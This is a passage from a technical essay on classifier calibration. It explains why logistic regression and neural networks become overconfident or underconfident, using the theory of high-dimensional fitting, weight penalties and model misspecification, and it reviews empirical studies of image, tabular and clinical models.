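The first equation means that the average prediction on the training data equals the base rate. If 5% of the training scans show a tumour, the predicted probabilities average exactly 5%. The second equation extends this to groups. If feature j is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the predicted number of tumours among smokers in the training data equals the actual number.

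Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them up gives a third fact, where z_i is the logit of example i:

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) z_i = 0.

This means the model can't be overconfident at every confidence level on the training data. If it were, its probabilities would be too high where the logit is positive and too low where the logit is negative. Both errors add a positive amount to the sum, so the sum couldn't be zero.

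This guarantee doesn't automatically apply to new data. The last layer of a neural network satisfies the same equations when its training loss reaches a minimum, and a network that fits every label satisfies them almost trivially, because every p_i is close to y_i. The guarantee holds on new data only if the fitted weights are close to the ones that minimize the expected loss.

Classical statistics shows that a linear classifier becomes well calibrated as the number of examples n grows, if the number of features stays fixed and the labels follow a logistic model. The fitted weights are then nearly unbiased, and their errors shrink like 1/√n, so the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, which are calibrated. Bai and colleagues point out that the calibration error also shrinks like 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. With ten features and 100,000 examples,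 we should expect fitting to cause very little miscalibration and no particular tendency towards overconfidence.

### Too few examples per feature

Logistic regression can need far more than the commonly recommended five or ten examples per feature, as Sur and Candès (2018) showed in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent, normally distributed features, and drew the labels from a logistic model. The true logits had a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so about 95% of the true probabilities were between 0.011 and 0.989.

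The model had the right form and five examples per feature, but its fitted weights centred on 1.5 times their true values. They scattered around those centres with a standard deviation of 4.7, when the true weights had a typical size of 5. The classical formula gives a standard deviation of 2.7. With ten examples per feature, the weights were still 1.17 times too large on average. The inflation was the same when each feature could only be 0, 1 or 2, as in genetic data, so it doesn't depend on the features being normally distributed.

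The logits are inflated because the model fits chance patterns, as more flexible models do. With 800 adjustable weights, logistic regression can fit a combination of features that separates the training examples better than the true weights do. The fitting equations then set the size of the logits to match this separation. New examples don't share the chance patterns, so the logits are too large for them.

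### From wrong weights to wrong probabilities

For normally distributed features, Bai and colleagues derived exactly how errors in the weights affect calibration. Let w* be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one, ‖w*‖ and ‖ŵ‖ their lengths, and θ the angle between them. The calibration error at level p is

Δ_p = p − E[σ((‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z)].

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and E means the average over Z. The expression inside σ is the true logit of an input to which the model gives probability p. Its first term is the model's logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplied by a constant. Its second term is the part of the true logit that the fitted weights don't capture, which varies between inputs even when the model gives them the same probability.

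If ŵ points in the right direction but is too long, θ is zero and the second term disappears. The true logit is then a fixed fraction of the model's logit. This is the same error as multiplying the logits of a calibrated model by a number above 1.

A wrong direction reduces cos θ, which brings the average true logit closer to zero. It also adds the variation in the second term, which doesn't change the average logit but lowers the average probability, because σ flattens as it approaches 1. Suppose half the inputs have a true logit of 0 and half have a true logit of 4. The average logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74.

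We can put the numbers from Sur and Candès into this formula. If we count the length of the true weight vector as 1, the fitted vector has a component of 1.499 along the true direction and a random component of 0.949 at right angles to it. Its length is √(1.499² + 0.949²) = 1.77, and cos θ = 1.499/1.77 = 0.845, so θ is about 32 degrees. The multiplier in the first term is 0.845/1.77 = 0.476, and the standard deviation of the second term is 2.24 × 0.535 = 1.20.

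A prediction of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. The true logit for such inputs averages 0.476 × 2.20 = 1.05, and averaging σ(1.05 + 1.20 Z) over Z gives 0.694. So when this model gives an input a 90% chance of belonging to class 1, the real chance is about 69%. The excess length alone would have lowered the real chance from 90% to 78%, and the wrong direction alone to 81%.

The table gives the same calculation for other predictions, and for the case with ten examples per feature.

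| Model's probability | True rate, 10 examples per feature | True rate, 5 examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

With five examples per feature, a prediction of 0.99 implies an error rate of 1%, but the actual rate is 15%. Comparing the mean prediction with the base rate wouldn't reveal this overconfidence, even on new data. The two classes are equally common in this simulation, so for every input that the model gives a class-1 probability of 0.9 when it should be 0.69, there is, on average, another that it gives 0.1 when it should be 0.31. These errors cancel in the mean class-1 probability but not in the mean confidence.

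### Overconfidence in proportion to d/n

The gap at 0.9 is 0.095 when d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples, is 0.1. It is 0.206 when d/n is 0.2, slightly more than twice as large. Bai and colleagues proved that this near-proportionality is general. They let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio, with normal features and labels from a logistic model. For a small enough ratio, the calibration error at every level p between 0.5 and 1 approaches

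C_p × d/n + smaller terms,

where C_p is positive. The model is therefore overconfident at every level of confidence, and its overall calibration error is also proportional to d/n. If we extend the trend in the two calculated gaps, a prediction of 0.9 would be too high by about 0.01 with 100 examples per feature.

This is consistent with the classical result, in which the error is equally likely to go either way, because that result keeps d fixed as n grows. The systematic error is of order d/n, while the chance variation from one training set to another is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the systematic error is larger when d is greater than √n, or more than about 100 features with 10,000 examples. With that many examples, a model with five features could easily come out slightly underconfident by chance, but one with 1,000 features almost certainly wouldn't.

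Bai and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating data with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. They calculated the calibration error exactly from the fitted and true weights, so their results contain no sampling noise from a test set. The model was overconfident at all four sample sizes, and more so with fewer examples. The theoretical curves almost matched the simulated ones, even at d/n = 0.25, where the ratio might have been too large for the theorem to hold.

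Bai and colleagues then tried real photographs, using the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features per image, or about eight images per feature. A five-class logistic regression was overconfident on the 5,000 test images. This could have come from the model's form rather than the shortage of data, because a linear model is a poor description of how pixels determine what is in a photograph. So they replaced the true labels with random labels drawn from the fitted model's probabilities, and trained a second model on those. The second model had the right form by construction but was even more overconfident, so a wrong form isn't necessary for overconfidence on these images.

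The direction of the error does depend on the shape of the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Bai and colleagues proved that any smooth symmetric curve that flattens throughout its upper half leads to overconfidence, if the loss used in training matches the curve. They also constructed a curve that steepens at first:

σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π,

with values of 0 below this range and 1 above it. Variation in the true logit raises the average probability where the curve steepens, and here the effect is strong enough to produce underconfidence. But in the simulations this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. It can't happen at every level, because a curve that levels off at 1 has to flatten somewhere. The counterexample shows that overconfidence isn't a universal law, but it has little bearing on logistic regression as people use it.

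### When no finite fit exists

As the number of examples per feature falls, the fitted weights grow. Once the training data become separable, the best-fitting weights are infinite, so the logits grow for as long as training continues.

Sur and Candès describe where this point lies for normally distributed features. If the features contain no information about the labels, the data become separable when there are fewer than two examples per feature, so 800 features are enough to classify about 1,600 examples perfectly. Informative features make separation easier. For the signal strength in their simulation, the formula puts the boundary at a d/n of about 0.33, or about three examples per feature. The simulation had 800 features and 4,000 examples, which was too many to be separable, but 2,400 examples would have been separable.

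In large datasets, the probability that a finite fit exists drops abruptly from near one to near zero at the boundary. Calibration worsens well before that point, however, as the table for five and ten examples per feature shows. A finite solution from the fitting software is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are reliable.

Beyond the boundary, an intermediate prediction carries almost no information. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* that the calibration error at level p approaches p − 0.5 there. When the weights are very large, the logit is small only for inputs almost exactly on the boundary between the predicted classes. The true probability for these inputs is one half on average, whether the model predicts 0.6 or 0.9.

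### Penalties on large weights

People usually fit logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The most common penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², added to the average training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is above zero, the weights that minimize this sum are finite even when the data are separable.

The penalty also changes the fitting equations. If it doesn't apply to the bias, the mean prediction on the training data still equals the base rate. But the equation for the logits becomes

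(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) z_i = λ‖w‖².

The right-hand side is positive, so the training labels agree with the predictions more strongly than the probabilities imply. On average, the model is underconfident on its training data. This can help, because an unpenalized model trained on limited data is overconfident on new examples, and the right amount of underconfidence in training offsets that. If the penalty is too large, the model is underconfident on new examples as well.

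Clarté and colleagues worked out this change for normally distributed features and labels from a probit model, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of the logistic one. As λ increased, logistic regression went from overconfident to underconfident. They then compared two common ways of choosing λ on held-out data, by the lowest error rate and by the lowest cross-entropy. Both gave very similar accuracy and loss, but in most settings choosing λ by cross-entropy made the model considerably less overconfident, and even mildly underconfident when there were few examples per feature. Choosing λ by error rate gave better calibration when there were many examples and the labels were noisy.

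Better calibration didn't always make individual probabilities more accurate. Clarté and colleagues compared each prediction with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which averages over all possible weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the training data. Among inputs to which logistic regression gave the same confidence, the Bayes-optimal probabilities varied more when λ was chosen by cross-entropy than when it was chosen by error rate. With cross-entropy, the average at each confidence level was closer to the truth, but the model was worse at distinguishing inputs within that level.

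The Bayes-optimal classifier also helps explain the overconfidence. Clarté and colleagues proved that it is calibrated however few examples there are. Its predictions account for uncertainty about the weights, whereas logistic regression predicts from a single weight vector as if it were correct. This difference may hardly affect accuracy. With ten examples per feature and moderate noise, unpenalized logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, against 17.3% for the Bayes-optimal classifier, but it was clearly overconfident. The Bayes-optimal classifier isn't a practical replacement because it requires knowing the noise level and the distribution the true weights came from.

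How large should the weights be? Berta and colleagues give a simple answer for two equally common classes whose features are normal with the same spread. A linear model is calibrated when the standard deviation of its logits within each class equals a number a, which is determined by its error rate:

error rate = Φ(−a/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For an error rate of 10%, a is 2.56, and for 20% it is 1.68. A model that makes twice as many errors therefore needs logits about a third smaller. Nothing in ordinary training on limited data enforces this match.

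A penalty on the weights doesn't guarantee calibration either, because its strength, λ, affects both their direction and their length. The λ that gives the best direction may leave the weights too long or too short. In one of Berta and colleagues' examples, with 2,000 training examples and 1,000 features, the λ with the lowest cross-entropy was best for neither direction nor length. Choosing λ for the best direction and then correcting the length would have lowered the cross-entropy by 2%. In other simulated settings, this lowered it by as much as 25%.

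In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) fitted a logistic regression with a penalty of fixed strength to 1,000 simulated examples with 2,000 features. Despite the penalty, a reliability diagram drawn from 20,000 test examples showed poor calibration.

Li and Sur also tested linear models on features from pretrained neural networks, a common approach when labels are scarce. The features came from real images, texts and molecules, but they simulated the labels from a logistic model.

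| Network and data | Training examples | Features | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, photographs | 300 | 512 | 0.12 |
| MiniLM, newsgroup posts | 800 | 384 | 0.14 |
| ChemBERTa, molecules | 800 | 768 | 0.14 |

These errors are about as large as the overconfident network's ECE of 0.135 in the invented example. Pretrained features may well make a linear model more accurate, but it can still have too few examples per feature.

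### The wrong shape

More data would fix all of the errors described so far, but it doesn't help when the model can't represent how the true probability depends on the features. Logistic regression assumes that the logit of the true probability is a weighted sum of the features. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) observes that logistic regression often gives well-calibrated probabilities, but only when its assumptions hold.

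They give one case in which the shape is exactly right. Suppose a single score follows a normal distribution in each class, with mean s₁ in class 1, mean s₀ in class 0 and the same variance v in both. If the classes are equally common, dividing one density by the other cancels the squared terms, and the logit of the true probability is

((s₁ − s₀)/v) × (s − (s₁ + s₀)/2),

which is a straight line in s. If the variances differ, a squared term remains. Very high and very low scores then both point to the class with the larger spread, and no straight line can describe that.

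Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the failure is severe. It has one feature, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1, between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

A logistic curve rises smoothly, so it can't follow these steps. By symmetry, the best curve passes through one half at x = 0. The slope b that minimizes the expected cross-entropy is about 1.45.

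| x | Model's probability, σ(1.45x) | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

At x = 0.9 the model is overconfident by 0.29, and at x = 1.1 it is underconfident by 0.17. On a reliability diagram, accuracy would stay at 0.5 for every confidence up to 0.81 and then jump to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12, even though the calculation assumes unlimited data and a model with only one feature. Mean confidence is 0.80 and overall accuracy is 0.75, a difference of 0.05, so comparing only these averages would miss more than half of the error.

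Rescaling the logits wouldn't help, because 1.45 is already the slope with the lowest loss. The overconfidence near the centre and the underconfidence further out balance each other in the fitting equation. The only logistic model that is perfectly calibrated on these data has a slope of zero and always predicts one half. Training moves away from that model because its cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 at the best slope. Here, minimizing a proper loss makes calibration worse but makes the predictions much more informative.

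When the linear form is wrong, the fitted weights also depend on the choice of loss. *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* (2025) shows that a model is calibrated if the same weights are best under every suitable loss, a condition that models of the wrong form generally fail. In the example with two uniform classes, minimizing squared error gives a slope of about 1.15 instead of 1.45. This suggests a rough check for real data. If the two losses give clearly different weights even with plenty of examples, the linear form is probably wrong.

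Minimizing cross-entropy doesn't necessarily choose the model whose probabilities are closest to the truth. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) compares models by the average absolute difference between predicted and true probabilities. If the best model in the family has an average error of ε, the one that minimizes cross-entropy can have an error of order √ε, so an ε of 0.01 can become an error of order 0.1. This is a worst case, but it can occur even when every model in the family avoids probabilities near 0 and 1.

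Other mismatches barely affect calibration. Clarté and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to labels from a probit model, and the calibration error at a prediction of 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 as the number of examples grew. The error never reaches zero because the two curves have slightly different shapes, but it is too small to detect with any realistic test set. The size of the error depends on how much the true probabilities differ from the assumed shape, and in real data they will nearly always differ somewhat.

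A model can leave out relevant features and still be calibrated. For example, a model that ignores every feature and predicts the base rate is calibrated. Leaving out a feature harms calibration when the relation between the remaining features and the label no longer has a logistic shape. Common examples are missing squared terms and missing interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Ebrahim (2026), in a master's thesis on checking how well logistic regression fits, compared about 30 statistical tests for such faults and recommends also looking at a calibration plot, because the tests often miss them.

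The usual remedy is to add features. A logistic regression could reproduce the steps in the uniform example with features that mark whether x is above −1 and whether it is above 1. But if we don't know where the steps are, we need many more features. Suppose a hospital has 50 measurements on each of 5,000 patients, so d/n is 0.01. Splitting every measurement into ten ranges produces about 450 features and raises d/n to 0.09. That is close to the ratio at which a prediction of 0.9 was right only 81% of the time in the normal simulation. The hospital would reduce the error of shape but increase the overconfidence from limited data.

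### Adjustments that a network can learn

In the uniform example, we could lower the cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.35 without looking at x again, by replacing every probability above 0.81 with 1, every probability below 0.19 with 0, and everything in between with one half. If a model is perfectly calibrated, no adjustment based only on its predicted probabilities can lower the cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues extended this to nearly calibrated models by considering only gradual adjustments and measuring how much they can reduce the loss.

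For squared error, an adjustment replaces each probability f with f + η(f), where the slope of η is never steeper than 1. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such adjustment can achieve. Then

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ G ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The left-hand inequality has a short proof. Suppose η is a gradual function with values between −1 and 1, and β is the average of (Y − f) × η(f), where Y − f is the model's error. Replacing f with f + βη(f) changes the expected squared error by −2β² + β² × (average of η²), which is at most −β². If the new prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end lowers the loss further. The smooth calibration error is the largest β that any such η gives, so a model with a smooth calibration error of 0.1 could always reduce its expected squared error by at least 0.01.

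A similar result holds for cross-entropy if the adjustments apply to the logits, with a slope of at most 1 and a size of at most 4. If no such adjustment can lower the loss by more than G, the smooth calibration error is at most √(G/2). For example, when G is 0.005, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. Conversely, if the calibration error is small when measured in a matching way on the logits, these adjustments can lower the loss only slightly.

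This helps explain how a network could be better calibrated than a linear model. Training a logistic regression can scale or shift its logits but can't apply a nonlinear function to them, so a simple curve may still lower its loss after training. A network can approximate such a curve with an extra layer or two. If the curve would lower the loss noticeably, further training of a deep enough network should find it, or its developers would have a reason to add a layer. Decision trees have the same advantage in a simpler form, since a tree can change the probability at any leaf without affecting the others.

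Błasiok and colleagues prove part of this argument. They consider training that minimizes the expected squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, such as its depth. If every gradual adjustment stays within the family of models and adds at most 1 to the complexity, the trained model's smooth calibration error is at most √λ. For λ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. Extending the result to real networks is informal, because nobody has shown that gradient descent solves such a problem or reliably finds the adjustments.

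The argument is also about expected loss, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. The two losses are close when a network learns from a massive dataset, and Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why recent networks are often better calibrated than earlier image classifiers, which fitted every label in a small dataset. In the uniform example, a network trained on a million examples could learn that the probability stays at one half between −1 and 1. Trained on 20 examples, the same network could fit each label there separately and be nearly certain about inputs equally likely to belong to either class. Logistic regression would probably do better with those 20 examples, because it has only a slope and a bias to estimate, but with a million it would still give 0.79 at x = 0.9 instead of one half.

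## What have measurements on real models found?

Over more than twenty years, studies have reached different conclusions about how well calibrated trained classifiers are. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much data each model had, how long it trained and which measure the researchers used. Neural networks appeared well calibrated in 2005, overconfident in 2017 and, on one large image dataset, underconfident in 2025. Direct comparisons with logistic regression are rarer and also disagree.

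### Neural networks in 2005 and 2017

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared several kinds of classifier on two-class problems. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, pushed theirs away from both ends, so their reliability diagrams showed the S-shaped curve of an underconfident model. Neural networks, which were small at the time, were well calibrated.

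In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were no longer well calibrated. Their best-known comparison is between LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, and a ResNet with 110 layers. They trained both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on 10,000 others. The table also includes their results for the same two networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

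| Data | Network | Test error | ECE | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 4.85% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet's mean confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above its accuracy. Chance explains little of the ResNet's gap, because with 10,000 test images and 15 bins, a calibrated model would have an average ECE of at most about 0.016. The ResNet still had the lower test loss because its higher accuracy outweighed its overconfidence.

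The two networks' ECEs are much closer on CIFAR-10, but the ResNet made few errors there, which limits how overconfident it could be. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence implied an error rate of 1.6%, and its actual error rate was nearly four times as high. LeNet's average confidence implied an error rate within 3 percentage points of its actual 15.6%.

The comparison shows a difference between a small network, LeNet, and a large one. LeNet isn't a linear model, though it is often treated as the simple one here, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about logistic regression.

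In the same paper, a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet had an ECE of only 5.5%, though its test error of 22.3% was not far below the 27.8% on CIFAR-100. Its training set had 1.3 million images, almost thirty times as many as CIFAR-100's. This is the result we should expect if limited data causes overconfidence, but it isn't a controlled test, because ImageNet differs from CIFAR-100 in other ways too, including its thousand classes.

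### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one aspect of the network or its training at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose as they made ResNets deeper and as they made 14-layer ResNets wider. Even the smallest of these networks was somewhat miscalibrated. Adding batch normalization, which standardizes the values passed between layers during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated at both high and low learning rates.

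Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. So someone who chooses the amount of weight decay by accuracy will probably choose too little for good calibration.

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Error then fell further, from 29% to 27%, while loss rose. They also recorded the number they would have to divide the logits by to minimize loss on held-out data. This number rose throughout training, which is direct evidence that the logits were becoming too large. Soudry and colleagues also saw test error fall while test loss rose on CIFAR-10.

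Guo and colleagues write that they can't claim causality. Depth, width and batch normalization help a network fit its training data, so their experiments can't separate the effect of architecture from that of a closer fit. In the CIFAR-5m experiments, overconfidence appeared during training with no change in architecture, which suggests that the closer fit matters more.

### Accurate and well-calibrated image models

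By 2021, the most accurate image models were no longer the most overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families, using 40,000 ImageNet images for the main test and 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT models were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. BiT is a type of ResNet, so the ResNet design doesn't make overconfidence inevitable.

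Within most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but here it was small compared with the differences between families. After temperature scaling, the BiT results were similar to those of the 2017 ResNets, so the two sets of models had differed mainly in the overall size of their logits.

Most of these models were pretrained, meaning they first learned from another, usually larger, dataset. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one BiT model had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three dataset sizes, and a larger one had ECEs of 0.027, 0.031 and 0.024.

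Using 300 times as much data didn't help, which seems to count against the generalization gap as an explanation for overconfidence. On that explanation, reusing a limited training set makes a network overconfident as its training and test errors separate. Part of the reason the extra data didn't help is that temperature scaling removes any general tendency towards overconfidence, which is the error the generalization gap would cause. The extra images were also used only for pretraining, and all the BiT models then learned the ImageNet classes from the same 1.3 million labelled images.

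Some results from further BiT experiments are harder to reconcile with this explanation. With the number of pretraining steps fixed, using fewer images means repeating each one more often, yet the number of images had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining on a fixed dataset made models more accurate but worse calibrated, as the explanation predicts. To test the explanation properly, we would need each model's training error on ImageNet as well as its test error.

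Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers also remained better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect architecture is the reason, since neither of the two best-calibrated families uses convolution. So although limited data may explain why a network is overconfident overall, it doesn't explain everything about its calibration.

### Networks trained from scratch

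Large-scale pretraining isn't always possible, and without it overconfidence returns. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) trained Wide ResNets from scratch on three small-image datasets. They then froze the layers that compute features, replaced the classification layers, and trained only the new layers on the same images.

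| Data | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, new classification layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 21.7% | 7.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was even more overconfident than the 2017 ResNet, although Jordahn and Olmos stopped training based on validation loss. Its error rate was 28%, but its confidence implied a rate of about 7%, if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

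Retraining the classification layers barely changed accuracy, but it halved the test loss on CIFAR-100, from 2.26 to 1.13. It also lowered the training loss, from 0.116 to 0.089, so a closer fit to the training labels doesn't always increase overconfidence. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because each result without retraining comes from a single training run, and the retrained results are the best of several layer sizes.

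### Underconfidence in newer vision models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the test images and had an ECE of 0.094, so if it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 0.77. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE, 0.038.

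This underconfidence probably comes from how developers train these models. For example, label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a lower number, often about 0.9. A network that matched those targets exactly would be underconfident wherever it was right more than 90% of the time. Hekler and colleagues list regularization, data augmentation, pretraining and architecture as possible causes, but didn't vary them separately.

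They then tested the models on images unlike the training data. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of the newer models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. A change in the data usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which moves any model towards overconfidence. A model that starts out underconfident therefore gets closer to calibration at first, so the fall in ECE doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models are more robust.

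The results on ImageNet didn't carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four kinds of pretrained network on biomedical datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use convolution, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. When they corrupted the images of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error in every model. The smallest dataset, of breast ultrasound images, is too small to rank models by ECE with much confidence.

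Adapting a well-calibrated model can also make its calibration worse. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested one version of CLIP on four variants of ImageNet and measured an average accuracy of 57.2% and an average ECE of 5.0%. Three methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled test images raised accuracy to between 58.5% and 63.2%, but raised average ECE to between 10.9% and 28.5%. The most accurate of the three had the highest ECE. The paper reduces this calibration error by spreading the probabilities out again, which suggests that adaptation had made CLIP overconfident.

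The same model can be underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), tuning CLIP's text prompts on labelled examples left it underconfident on the classes in those examples and overconfident on new classes.

### Logistic regression and networks on 30 datasets

Unlike the studies since 2017 described so far, *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares neural networks directly with logistic regression. Shaker and Hüllermeier trained logistic regression and networks with two to four hidden layers on 30 two-class datasets, which had 130 to 14,980 rows and 4 to 299 features. They tuned the settings of both models and averaged the results over five rounds of tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

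| Average over 30 datasets | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| Squared error | 0.092 | 0.112 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.332 | 0.399 |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.077 |

Logistic regression does better than the network on every measure except ECE. But the listed ECE values can't be correct if they are the usual weighted average, which can never exceed the cross-entropy of the same predictions, by the argument given earlier for training data. On the bank dataset, logistic regression has a listed ECE of 0.103 and a cross-entropy of 0.022. Perhaps the calculation gave nearly empty bins the same weight as full ones. Even a correct ECE would be mostly noise on the smaller datasets, where only 13 to 50 test rows are divided among 20 bins.

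Cross-entropy is more trustworthy here, although it also depends on accuracy. Logistic regression had lower cross-entropy than the network on 22 of the 30 datasets. The network did better on three datasets with only four or five features and more than 300 rows per feature. On one, a set of 5,404 speech sounds, its cross-entropy was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. With so many rows per feature, more data would hardly have helped logistic regression, so its linear form probably limited it.

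Some of the network's bad results reflect poor training. On one dataset, its accuracy was 65.2%, about the same as always predicting the more common class, while logistic regression's was 99.9%.

Logistic regression also gave poor probabilities on some datasets with many features. On 145 software components with 94 features each, it got 70% of the answers right, but its cross-entropy was 0.72, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always predicting a probability of one half.

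The Hill-Valley dataset has 1,212 rows and 100 features. Logistic regression was wrong on only 4.3% of the test rows, but its cross-entropy was 0.91. If the errors account for nearly all of this, the average loss per error was about 21, which corresponds to a probability of around one in a billion for the correct class. Its squared error was 0.043, the same as its error rate, as we would expect if nearly every prediction was close to 0 or 1. A linear model behaves this way when its training data are separable or nearly so. The network did worse, with a cross-entropy of 1.74 and an accuracy of 62%.

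### Simulated data with known probabilities

On real data, we can't tell how much of a measured calibration error is noise. Simulations avoid this problem because the true probabilities are known. Shaker and Hüllermeier simulated 1,000 examples from two normal distributions with the same spread. Logistic regression came closer to the true probabilities than a random forest or a support vector machine. When they gave the two classes different spreads, logistic regression's probabilities became biased.

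Networks can also be well calibrated with fairly little data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, trained several kinds of network on 250 to 10,000 examples with two features. The two classes shared a centre and differed only in how far their points tended to lie from it. The networks were reasonably well calibrated where training examples were common, and improved with more data. In the sparse outer region, they were calibrated only when the true probabilities happened to match the networks' extrapolations.

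Using only two features can limit a network's chances of finding false patterns. Grefsrud and colleagues also trained each network 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. Because the classes surround the same centre, the best logistic regression on these features would predict one half everywhere, making it perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Clinical prediction with 200 to 3,000 patients

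In the most careful recent comparison, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) registered the analysis in advance and simulated patients with known risks. The main simulations had eight features, 200 to 3,000 training patients, and an outcome that affected 3%, 10% or 30% of patients.

The linear model was a logistic regression with a penalty that removes the main bias in its weights. Ebrahim compared it with three tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. These are large neural networks trained on millions of simulated tables. They take the training patients' data as a prompt and predict the risk of new patients without further training.

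Ebrahim mainly measures overconfidence by the calibration slope, which is how much the true logit rises, on average, when the model's logit rises by 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With 200 patients and an outcome rate of 10%, the median slope for logistic regression was between 0.72 and 0.75. So if the model's logits for two patients differed by 2, their true logits differed by about 1.5 on average.

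This happened even with 25 patients per feature because only about 20 of the 200 patients had the outcome. A label carries the most information about the weights when both classes are equally likely. Its variance is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so 200 patients at 10% provide roughly as much information as 72 from balanced classes, or nine per feature. At a rate of 3%, only about six patients had the outcome, and the slope fell to 0.53 even when the model had the right form. Removing the bias from the weights doesn't prevent this, because their random errors still make the predictions too extreme.

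The foundation models were less overconfident on small samples. With 200 patients and a rate of 10%, TabICLv2 had a median slope of 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 tended slightly towards underconfidence, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 for 200 and 500 patients. But the uncertainty was too large for Ebrahim to call any of the three better than logistic regression at the 10% rate. At a rate of 3% with 200 patients, all three had clearly better slopes than logistic regression.

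TabPFN is a large network, but its training can make it less overconfident than a linear model with nine weights. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training teaches TabPFN to approximate an average over the possible explanations of a dataset. The Bayes-optimal classifier described earlier is calibrated because it takes the same kind of average, whereas logistic regression relies on a single set of weights. TabPFN has this advantage only if the new dataset resembles the simulated ones it learned from.

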